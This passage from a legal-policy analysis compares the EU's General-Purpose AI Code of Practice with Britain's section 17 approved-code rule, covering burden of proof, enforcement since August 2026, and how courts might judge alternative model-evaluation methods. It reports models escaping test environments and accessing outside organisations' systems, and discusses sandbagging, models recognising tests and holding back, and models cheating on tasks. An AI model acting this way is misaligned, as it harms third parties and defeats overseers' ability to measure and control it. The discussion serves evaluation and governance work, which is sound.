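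The Code has three separately written chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters deal with Article 53, and the safety and security chapter deals with Article 55.

Model providers had better access than anyone else to the experts drafting the code. The experts held special workshops for them, while other participants mostly sent written comments or attended large online meetings where few could speak. The Act partly supports this, because it names providers as participants in the drafting and gives researchers, campaigners and others only a supporting role. Providers also understand the technology best. But the code would have failed if no major provider had been willing to sign it, so the experts had a strong reason to respect the companies' objections.

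The experts could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did, whereas the committees that write European technical standards normally need everyone's agreement. There was no formal vote on the final text. The experts wrote it, the companies decided whether to sign, and EU and national officials decided whether it was good enough. If a provision turns out to be too weak, each group can blame the others. Outsiders will also struggle to find out who argued for it, because the experts had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

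Responsibility is clearer in Britain, where HSE and a minister both have to agree to the text of a safety code.

### Three ways to show compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give providers three ways to show that they meet their duties:

- They can comply with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities presume it meets the duties the standard covers.
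- They can rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists.
- They can show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models is in sight, so for now every provider either relies on the Code or has to show alternative means of compliance.

Following the Code gives a provider less protection than following a standard would. The Commission calls it "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" in its guidelines, but the Act attaches no presumption of compliance to it. Like a British approved code, the Code is therefore not a safe harbour. A signatory could carry out every measure in it and still be found to have fallen short of Article 55 because its evaluation was inadequate given what it knew about its own model.

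The Code also needed an official assessment before providers could rely on it. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, published assessments finding it adequate.

### "Approved" codes and "general validity"

The Act was unclear about which codes providers could rely on. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code must show alternative means of compliance, but the original Article 56(6) described two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code covered providers' duties and published their conclusion. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. This would give the code "general validity" throughout the EU.

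Only the second procedure used the word "approve", and the Commission never carried it out for the GPAI Code. On a literal reading, the Code therefore had no legal effect, and even companies that followed it fully still had to show alternative means of compliance. One of the Commission's question-and-answer pages seemed to support this reading. However, the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 treated a positive assessment as enough. This interpretation makes better sense of the Act, because EU data protection law also has one step that lets companies rely on a code and a later, more formal step that gives the code general validity.

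It was also unclear what general validity would do. If it only let providers rely on the Code, it would have added little to the assessment. But it might have made the Code the only way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. That would have been stricter than Queensland's law, which accepts any method at least as safe as the one in the state's code, because a provider with a better test would still have had to run the Code's test.

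*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the second procedure with effect from 27 July 2026, so the Commission can no longer give a code general validity. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The legislators explained in recital 41 of the preamble that the power to give a code general validity was not strictly necessary because codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They added that providers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed positively.

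The amendment leaves the word "approved" in Articles 53 and 55, although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving such a code. The recital also cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, but the intended reference must be Article 55(2). Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but courts use them to interpret unclear wording. A court would be unlikely to decide that legislators had kept a system of codes that nobody could rely on.

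The Commission can still impose detailed rules on companies that did not sign, in one way. Article 56(9), which the legislators did not change, lets it adopt common rules for all providers if the drafters fail to produce a code or the code proves inadequate. This threat gave providers a reason to cooperate in 2025, since the Commission's own rules might have suited them less.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the AI Act. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

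The Act does not clearly allow a provider to sign only the part of a code that deals with Article 55, as xAI did. It does let providers whose models pose no systemic risk limit themselves to the parts on Article 53. The Commission accepted xAI's signature. Under its guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties in that chapter. Because partial signing helps companies and the Commission tolerates it, a court may never have to decide whether it is lawful.

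Suppose the AI Office asks Anthropic, xAI and Meta how they assessed whether their newest models could help someone make a biological weapon. Assuming all three models fall under Article 55, Anthropic and xAI can answer by showing how they carried out the Code's safety chapter. Meta has to describe its own approach and explain why it satisfies Article 55. If the AI Office then asks about copyright, Anthropic can still rely on the Code, but xAI, like Meta, cannot.

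### What the Commission offers signatories and asks of others

Most of the practical difference between signing and not signing comes from the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

For companies that follow the Code, the European Commission will focus on checking whether they keep their commitments. It also promises them "increased trust". During the first year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and to help them comply. That concession ended on 2 August 2026.

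A signatory may also receive a smaller fine if it breaks the Act. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a provider has made in a code. The guidelines mention only commitments that the provider has implemented, which the Commission "may" treat as a mitigating factor. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it should therefore not expect a smaller fine. The guidelines do not specify how much smaller the fine would be for other signatories.

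The European Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain how those measures ensure compliance. It suggests doing this with a "gap analysis", which compares their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may receive more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

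The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page of filing instructions, lists the safety frameworks and model reports that signatories submit under the Code, as well as reports in which non-signatories explain how they "intend to comply" with the Act. Both groups must therefore describe what they do about safety, but a signatory can organise its account around a text that officials have already judged adequate.

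The Code itself is still not binding. The Commission says it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so a signatory that breaks a commitment has not necessarily broken the law. The signatory could presumably argue that it met the underlying duty in another way, as a British employer can after departing from an approved code. The Act sets out no procedure for this, and the Commission has not explained how much proof it would want.

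### The Code and section 17, stage by stage

The table compares section 17 with the rules for the GPAI Code as they stand since July 2026.

| Stage | Section 17 | GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | HSE approves the code after consultation and with a minister's consent | The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate, taking account of the Board's opinion |
| Who is bound | Nobody has to follow the code, but it can count against any employer with the relevant duty | Nobody has to sign, and companies can sign some chapters and not others |
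| Trigger | The prosecution proves that the defendant departed from a relevant provision | The provider has not adhered to the code |
| Burden | The defendant must satisfy the court that it met the duty in another way | The provider must show alternative adequate means, but the Commission must find an infringement before it can impose a fine for one |
| Standard of proof | The balance of probabilities for the defendant | The Act sets none |
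| Decision-maker | Magistrates or a jury | The Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |
| Effect of following the code | Evidence of compliance | A way of demonstrating compliance, and a possible reduction in any fine |

The two systems differ most in what triggers the duty to explain. A British employer has to justify itself to a court only after a prosecutor has proved a particular departure from the approved code. A provider of a general-purpose model has to explain itself because it didn't sign the EU's Code, even if it uses identical methods and nothing has gone wrong. The EU's system is closer in this respect to comply or explain in company law, except that the explanation goes to a regulator that can demand more information.

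Who decides the case also matters. HSE has to persuade magistrates or jurors who had no part in writing the code, whereas the Commission facilitated the drafting of the GPAI Code, judged it adequate, investigates providers and decides whether to fine them. A provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. But by then the provider may have spent years answering the Commission's questions, and its model may have been obsolete for most of that time.

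### Does the gap analysis reverse the burden of proof?

To prepare a gap analysis, a provider would go through the Code measure by measure, describe what it does instead and explain each difference. The provider would therefore give the regulator a list of its own departures from the Code, whereas in Britain a prosecutor has to prove a departure from an approved code. The provider would also have to discuss every measure in the Code, not only those relevant to a particular charge.

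The exercise also encourages people to treat the Code as the standard everyone must meet. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is informed advice, but the Act requires companies to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters of a voluntary code. The British law firm that wanted alternatives to be "every bit as effective" as an approved code similarly used the code as the standard in place of the legal requirement.

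There are good reasons not to call this a reversal of the burden of proof. The Commission mentions the gap analysis only as an example, in non-binding guidelines. A provider could instead explain directly how its methods meet the Act's requirements. Neither the guidelines nor the Act requires anyone to treat an unexplained gap as a breach, whereas section 17 would.

Part of the burden comes from the Act itself, under which companies outside the Code "shall demonstrate" alternative adequate means of compliance. While supervising a provider, the AI Office can reasonably wait for the provider to explain itself and keep asking questions until satisfied. So at this stage the provider carries the burden in practice, with or without a gap analysis.

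Before it can impose a fine, however, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the Act. In competition cases, which also lead to large fines, the Commission has to prove the infringement, and the EU courts give the company the benefit of any doubt. The courts would probably start from the same principle under the AI Act.

Suppose a provider that hasn't signed the Code uses its own method to assess the risk that its model could help with cyberattacks. Experts disagree about whether the method meets the state of the art, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the Commission accused the provider of failing to evaluate its model properly, the provider should win because the Commission would not have proved its case, whereas a British defendant in the same position would lose under section 17.

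The Commission could instead argue that "shall demonstrate" creates a separate duty, which the provider broke by failing to show that its method was adequate. Evenly balanced evidence would then count against the provider. On this reading the Act would be tougher than section 17, because every company outside the Code would bear the burden of proof and the Commission would not have to prove that the company had departed from any particular measure.

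The Court of Justice has not ruled on this. The provider could reply that the Code is meant to be voluntary and that a company should not be fined merely because it declined to sign and then failed to persuade the regulator. It could also invoke the presumption of innocence, which applies in competition cases that can end in a fine. The Commission's best answer is that the legislators chose the word "shall" and that providers know far more about their own models than officials do. The English Court of Appeal relied on a similar argument about who knows more in *R v Davies*.

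The provider has the better argument about fines. Article 55(2) describes how companies can show that they meet the duties in Article 55(1), and it would be odd to fine a company that had met those duties for explaining itself badly. So although the gap analysis shifts the work of explaining onto the provider, the provider would probably not lose a case in which the evidence is evenly balanced.

Even so, many companies may sign simply to avoid the extra work of staying outside the Code. A signatory can expect fewer questions and can base its answers on an agreed text. A company that does not sign has to write its own justification, update it as its models change and accept that officials may ask to test those models more often. For a small provider without a legal department, this work could matter more than a remote chance of being fined.

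### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small has to rely heavily on what providers tell it, which helps explain why the Commission wants non-signatories to compare themselves with the Code.

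According to the Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become its lead scientific adviser. Anyone can report a suspected breach through a new complaint tool.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, but the requests suggested to him that it now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have decided whether to rely on the Code.

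Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office something more specific to ask about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, did not publicly name the companies, but said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the Office's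 requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. A few days earlier, Virkkunen had told the expert panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Signing the Code did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from a formal inquiry. This is consistent with the guidelines, under which signatories get more trust and a different enforcement focus, but not immunity. The first serious test of the Act therefore concerns companies that chose the officially recommended way of complying. If the Commission finds that they followed the Code and still managed their risks badly, it will have to decide whether to fault the companies or revise the Code. It must review the Code at least every two years in any case.

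### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents, since both happened while the companies were testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before its release.

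Read literally, these exemptions would stop the Commission from punishing a company for how it tested an unreleased model, even if the model attacked somebody else's computers. There is a sensible reason for them, since a company that wants to know whether its model can hack into a network has to let it try, and might test less thoroughly if it could be fined for every accident. But the exemptions also leave a gap in enforcement at a dangerous stage, because testers often work with a model before its safeguards are in place.

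If the model was already on the market, the exemptions would not apply. If the company released the model later, the Commission could rely on the duties that applied from release. A provider must assess the risks of a model it offers, and an escape during testing is strong evidence of a risk. The Commission could therefore ask what the company learned from the escape and what it changed before release, without claiming any power over the test itself.

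A bolder argument is that the duty to assess risks begins before release. In its guidelines, the European Commission refers to evaluating models "throughout the entire model lifecycle" and encourages providers to cooperate with the AI Office during training. But it calls that cooperation informal, which suggests officials did not think they could always compel it. The guidelines also cannot override an exemption in the Act.

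The duty to report serious incidents might give the Commission another route. The Commission considers that this duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters outside the company's control. The quoted wording fits an attack on a model better than an attack by one. The Commission could argue that it covers both, but would still have to address the exemption if the model had not been released.

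British workplace law does not have this gap. Section 3 of the 1974 Act covers how an employer runs its business, whether or not it has put a product on sale. A laboratory that endangered its neighbours during an experiment could not defend itself by saying that the experiment was research. But the section protects only people's health and safety, so stolen data alone would not be a breach.

By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them that month or delay the decision until January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, and that it might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, the reading of the Act that lawyers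 dispute. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

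## Can a developer prove that a different test was as good?

A rule like section 17 works only if the prosecution can prove that the defendant departed from the code and the defendant can prove that it met the duty in another way. The well-run hotel's records and water samples made both proofs possible. Both are harder when the code covers testing AI models.

### What the GPAI Code requires of an evaluation

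The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to always consider four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. Signatories must carry out a full assessment before release, but lighter tests during development need not meet the same standard.

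Under Measure 3.2, evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art" and must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Otherwise, the signatory chooses its own methods. Examples of methods range from question sets to human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help.

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Reproducibility means another team using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate each part, such as using a large enough sample and keeping test questions out of the training data, but only as examples.

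Elicitation must also be at least state of the art. Signatories must minimise the risk of missing an ability and of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and give the model the kinds of tools it will have in ordinary use.

The testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A doctorate or three years' relevant work would be a sign of this. They must have adequate staff, computing time and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time to do the work competently, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

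Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for evaluators early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### Provisions a court could find breached

Some of these provisions concern facts a court could establish from records, while others restate the judgement it would have to make anyway.

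| Subject | A fact the court could establish | A judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Whether another team obtained consistent results with the same code and data | Whether the test was a good guide to real use |
| Elicitation | Whether the model had the tools it would have in ordinary use | Whether the elicitation was state of the art |
| Staff and resources | Who ran the tests, for how long and with how much computing time | Whether that was adequate |
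| Outside evaluators | Whether anyone independent tested the model | Whether they had suitable skills and enough access |
| Reporting | Whether the report to the AI Office included five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Whether the report justified releasing the model |

The easiest facts to prove concern people, time and paperwork. These matter, but they don't establish that a test was good, since a provider could leave the samples out of its report after an excellent test or include them after a poor one. The provisions on elicitation and validity bear most directly on whether a test missed something dangerous, but they are the vaguest.

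The Code repeats the phrase "state of the art" from Article 55 of the AI Act and defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". To prove a departure from the Code, a prosecutor would have to prove where the forefront was on the day of the test and that the provider was behind it. By then the prosecutor would have proved most of a breach of the Act itself, so a presumption based on this provision would add almost nothing.

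The figure of 20 business days looks more useful, but it is also only an example. A provider that finished in eight days would have to explain why, and it could argue that it had already built the test for an earlier model. A court could not find a departure from the code based on the number of days alone.

The requirement that testers match the skills of likely attackers is more promising. If a provider's own risk scenario describes criminals who retrain the model to remove its refusals, and its testers never tried that, the provider has clearly departed from the requirement. However, the provider writes the scenario, so it can make the requirement easier to meet by describing less skilled criminals.

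The Code avoids this problem in its rules on protecting models from theft, where the glossary defines outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the Code had defined misuse in similar terms, a court could have compared the provider's testing effort with a fixed standard, and two testers working for a week would clearly have fallen short.

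### Equal or superior outcomes by other means

The Code's main passage on alternative methods is recital (f) of the preamble. If providers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient alternative means, the recital recommends recognising those means as an advance in the state of the art and considering them for wider adoption.

The recital encourages innovation but does not excuse a provider from any measure in the Code. It also leaves open who judges the demonstration, how certain they must be and whether a slightly worse result could count as equal. A method that was just as good but no more efficient would not qualify, because the recital requires greater efficiency too.

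The word "outcomes" is awkward for tests because a test only produces information, which affects safety when someone acts on it, whereas a safeguard affects safety directly by stopping some attacks. The most sensible reading is probably that two tests have equal outcomes if they would lead a careful provider to the same decision about releasing the model or adding safeguards.

Recital (a) covers a different case. Providers will often need state-of-the-art methods, but a less advanced one is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A provider might therefore use a less advanced test on a model that cannot do even the simplest step of an attack. That test would not be conclusive for a model near the danger level.

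The security rules again go further, because Measure 6.2 lets a provider replace most of the listed security measures if the replacement achieves the same stated objective. The provider must justify the change in its report. Measure 6.2 is close to section 17, because a provider can depart from the method as long as it achieves the purpose. The objectives are also narrow enough for a security expert to check whether a replacement achieves them. One objective, for example, is to prevent unauthorised access to the company's network, and the measures listed for it include multi-factor authentication.

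The appendix on evaluations has no such clause. Under Measure 10.1, a provider that relies on an innovative method must keep a record of why it chose that method, but the Code does not set out how to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

### How other evaluation guides compare

*Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more exact in places. It advises outside evaluators on running automated tests. The Network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU.

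The guide's clearest rule is to divide the test tasks into three separate sets. Testers try out ideas on two to five tasks, then use 70–80% of the tasks to tune their prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score and do not look at them until the tuning is finished, because tuning on those tasks would make the score too high. The guide calls failing to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

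A court could apply such a rule because logs would show whether the testers had opened the final tasks early. The prosecution would not need to prove anything about the state of the art. The exact percentages would be harder to enforce, since the guide calls them a rule of thumb and says a very large set of tasks needs a smaller share for tuning.

However, the guide leaves out some of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities, including human uplift studies and attempts to break through a model's safeguards. It also leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), network members were still discussing open questions about agents when they met in Seoul that month. The guide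 also treats as unresolved whether a version of a test that uses less computing power can count as good practice, which a developer accused of using too little would need to settle.

The International Network recommends scoring all answers the same way, but notes that a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. This is a good reason for a code not to fix the method of elicitation too exactly. Requiring one prompt for every model would be easy to enforce, but would sometimes make the tests worse.

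The network built on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on CAISI's draft guide between January and March 2026. The guide is voluntary, and CAISI asked readers which of its practices were established and which were still emerging. A regulator would have to settle that question before giving any of the practices legal force.

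Another American draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), would be still harder to use in court. It describes a four-stage process by which each organisation designs tests to suit its own aims. That may help a hospital or a bank decide whether to buy an AI system, but it gives a court no standard method to compare with a developer's test.

In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. It had still not published the document the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A framework that the public cannot read could not support a rule like section 17.

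### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose an approved code specifies an elicitation method for hacking tests and a developer uses a cheaper one. An expert later tries both methods on the same model, using 100 tasks for each from the same large pool. The model solves 30 tasks with the code's method and 24 with the developer's.

The gap is 6 percentage points, but chance could easily produce it. If the two methods were equally good, they would differ by at least that much in about a third of such trials. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of the difference:

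√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, so it runs from about 18 points worse than the code's method to about 6 points better.

Next, suppose the court would accept a method that solved up to 10 points fewer. The observed shortfall of 6 points is 4 points inside that limit, or 0.64 standard errors. This gives a probability of about 74% that the developer's method is good enough. The developer would succeed on the balance of probabilities but fail if the court required 95% confidence.

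More tasks would help. Suppose the two methods are in truth equally good and both solve 30% of tasks. For an 80% chance of meeting the 95% requirement, the expert would need this many tasks for each method:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 260

The first number in the brackets comes from the 95% requirement and the second from the 80% chance of success. If the expert also followed the International Network's starting proportions and kept 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, they would need roughly 870 to 1,300 tasks in total to have 260 for that score.

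The choice of standard of proof greatly affects how often a decision is wrong. With 100 tasks per method and a 10-point limit, an equally good method would pass on the balance of probabilities about 94% of the time, and a method that was 15 points worse would pass about 19% of the time. Under the 95% requirement, the equally good method would pass only about 46% of the time, and the worse one would almost never pass.

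These figures depend on treating the tasks as independent, meaning that success on one does not change the probability of success on another. If twenty of the tasks involved the same software flaw, the sample would contain less information than its size suggests. The calculation also uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, a reasonable approximation for these numbers.

The 74% figure also depends on a flat prior, which treats every possible difference between the methods as equally likely before the results are seen. A court that knew the developer had chosen its method purely to save money might reasonably start more sceptical.

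The last assumption is that the tasks represent a wider range of hacking problems. NIST's *New Report* describes statistical methods for dealing with this. A model's accuracy on a particular set of questions can differ from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and Executive Gov reports that NIST recommends calculating the two separately.

An expert can also compare the methods more precisely with the same 100 tasks by trying both methods on every task. Suppose both methods solve the same 22 tasks, the code's method alone solves another 8, and the developer's alone solves another 2. The totals are still 30 and 24, but neither method can have been given harder tasks, so the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. The probability that the developer's method is within the 10-point limit rises from 74% to about 90%.

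### Who decides how large a shortfall is acceptable?

The 10-point limit was an invention, and changing it changes the result. The table uses the original trial, with separate tasks for each method.

| Largest acceptable shortfall | Probability that the developer's method is good enough | Tasks per method for an 80% chance of meeting the 95% requirement, if the methods are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 44% | About 1,040 |
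| 10 points | 74% | About 260 |
| 15 points | 92% | About 115 |

The developer loses on the balance of probabilities if the limit is 5 points and wins if it is 10. If the developer could choose the limit after seeing the results, it would have reason to pick a generous one, and the prosecution's expert would have reason to pick a strict one. Researchers who test whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as an existing one face the same problem, and they are expected to set the limit before the clinical trial begins.

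The GPAI Code sets no limit for comparing two testing methods. Its nearest equivalent is a rule for comparing two models. A provider can omit some parts of the assessment if a new model scores no higher than an older, safe one on suitable tests, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

That standard would be difficult to apply to elicitation methods. If "negligible" meant one point, the expert in the example would need about 26,000 tasks per method. Nobody has that many good hacking problems, let alone realistic problems about weapons.

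A better approach would be to ask whether both tests would lead to the same decision. Signatories must define levels of risk by what a model can do, and allow for the chance that their tests missed something. Suppose a developer has committed to adding safeguards once a model can solve half the tasks. Scores of 24 and 30 are both far below that level, so the difference would not affect the decision. If the level were 28, the developer's method would miss a danger that the code's method had found.

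This also fits section 17 better than strictly requiring equal results, because a somewhat weaker test may meet the duty when a model is far from dangerous. But the developer sets its own risk levels under the GPAI Code, so someone independent would have to check that it had not set them conveniently high.

### When the score depends on effort

The calculation covers only chance variation between tasks. Both scores could still be wrong, and several features of AI testing make that likely.

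A model's score depends partly on elicitation effort. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. Testers can honestly report any of these figures, so a score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The International Network also warns that a model's performance depends on how long it reasons before answering. It refers to research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which larger testing budgets led to more successes on cyber tasks.

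Developers sometimes vary this effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reported practices of eight developers with the GPAI Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests. In some weapons-related tests, the company counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

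A comparison between two methods may hold only for the number of attempts tested. The developer's method might match the code's over five attempts, then stop improving while the code's method keeps finding solutions. If a real attacker could make a thousand attempts, equal scores after five would be very little evidence that the developer's test was as good.

A higher score is not always better evidence, either. Models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online or using solution files left in the test environment. Suppose logs showed that the model had cheated on seven of the 30 tasks it solved with the code's method. Only 23 real successes would remain, one fewer than with the developer's method, so an expert who compared only the totals would have wrongly judged the developer's test to be worse.

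### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Sometimes a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be being tested, and testers can report this. But the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

Comparing scores is weaker proof if a model can recognise a test and hold back. If the model held back in the same way under both methods, the scores would agree but both would be too low, so similar results would not show that either method had found what the model could do. If it recognised only one of the methods as a test, the scores would differ for a reason unrelated to the quality of the elicitation.

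### Outside evaluators without a common method

Independent evaluators do not yet have a common way of working, so running the test again may not settle such disputes. When NIST released its draft in January 2026, it said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

Even a carefully repeated test can give a different result. A model's output can vary between runs even when testers set it to be as predictable as possible, because of how the provider's computers process requests in groups. Companies that host the same model may also run it with different settings, some of which reduce its abilities, so an outsider testing one of these versions could get a lower score without making a mistake.

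Differences in access also affect test results. Outside evaluators testing models before release have mostly used external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They may meet refusals that a developer's own staff can switch off. If the developer's staff report 30 successes and the outside evaluators report 24, the gap may come from access rather than method. A court could not tell which without detailed records from both.

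### Tests that go out of date

Reference tests also lose their value. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish between them, or between two ways of eliciting their abilities. If a model solves 98 of 100 tasks with one method and 97 with the other, the test may have too few difficult tasks to show which method is better. Tasks can also end up in training data, so that a later model has memorized the answers.

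The GPAI Code requires providers to update their reports when new developments seriously undermine an earlier evaluation, or when the available methods improve enough to call their assessment into question. Providers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A court might not hear the case until years after the test. It would have to decide whether the method was good enough at the time, so an expert would need the same version of the model, the original tasks and software that could still run them. A developer that had deleted the old model might be unable to prove its case. The Code requires providers to keep documentation for at least ten years after release, but an expert could not rerun the test from documents alone.

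### Why physical precautions are easier to compare

Many workplace precautions are simpler to judge because the hazard is the same whether or not anyone is testing it. If an employer fits a different guard to a cutting machine, an inspector can measure the gaps and check whether a hand can reach the blade. If a hotel uses a different water treatment, it can measure the temperature and test samples for bacteria.

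The contrast has exceptions. The hotel with one clean sample could not prove that its water had been safe. The Class 0 rating came from physical tests but was still misleading about the cladding at Grenfell Tower. But a larger fire test exposed the danger in 2001.

Some AI tests allow a similar check. A simulated computer network can be very like a real one, so an expert could compare two methods of testing hacking ability under fairly realistic conditions. But nobody can check a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons by having someone build and release a real weapon. Testers have to use safer tasks that resemble parts of the process, and the court would have to decide how much the results revealed about the whole. A developer could therefore defend an alternative test more easily for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

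### What records, shared tasks and replication could prove

Defenders of a rule like section 17 could reply that developers can overcome much of this difficulty by preparing before a dispute arises, as the well-run hotel did.

A developer could start with full records, which can prove how it tested the model. A provider that follows the GPAI Code must already report how it elicited the model's abilities and how it scored the results. The International Network recommends keeping complete logs and recording the exact model version and every setting that the testers tried and rejected. It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plans before testing. This would stop a developer from trying several methods and reporting only the one with the most reassuring result. Records still cannot show what a method the developer never tried would have found.

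An independent body could compare the two methods by running both on a large set of unpublished reference tasks, which it would replace as models improved. NIST has started something similar by testing models on data they have not seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that interpret images, so the independent body could copy its approach but would have to adapt it to test for dangerous capabilities.

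This is more practical because few companies are involved. The experts who led work on the GPAI Code said in a statement, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that they had drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A public body could feasibly compare methods for that many companies, though not for every factory in Britain. The experts also wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply as the field developed, and that guidance could include the largest acceptable shortfall for each kind of test.

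Outside replication may also become easier. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations with employee-like access. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessments would first cover how companies monitor and control the AI systems they use internally, so evaluators would need a wider role to check tests for dangerous capabilities.

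Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, a developer could claim that, on a given set of tasks and with a stated budget, its method finds a success rate at most 10 points lower than the code's method does. An evaluator with the right access could check this claim. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming against their developers, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

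Government bodies are moving cautiously towards firmer standards. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out plans to work with companies to develop best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. The institute said it was not seeking to make any requirements compulsory.

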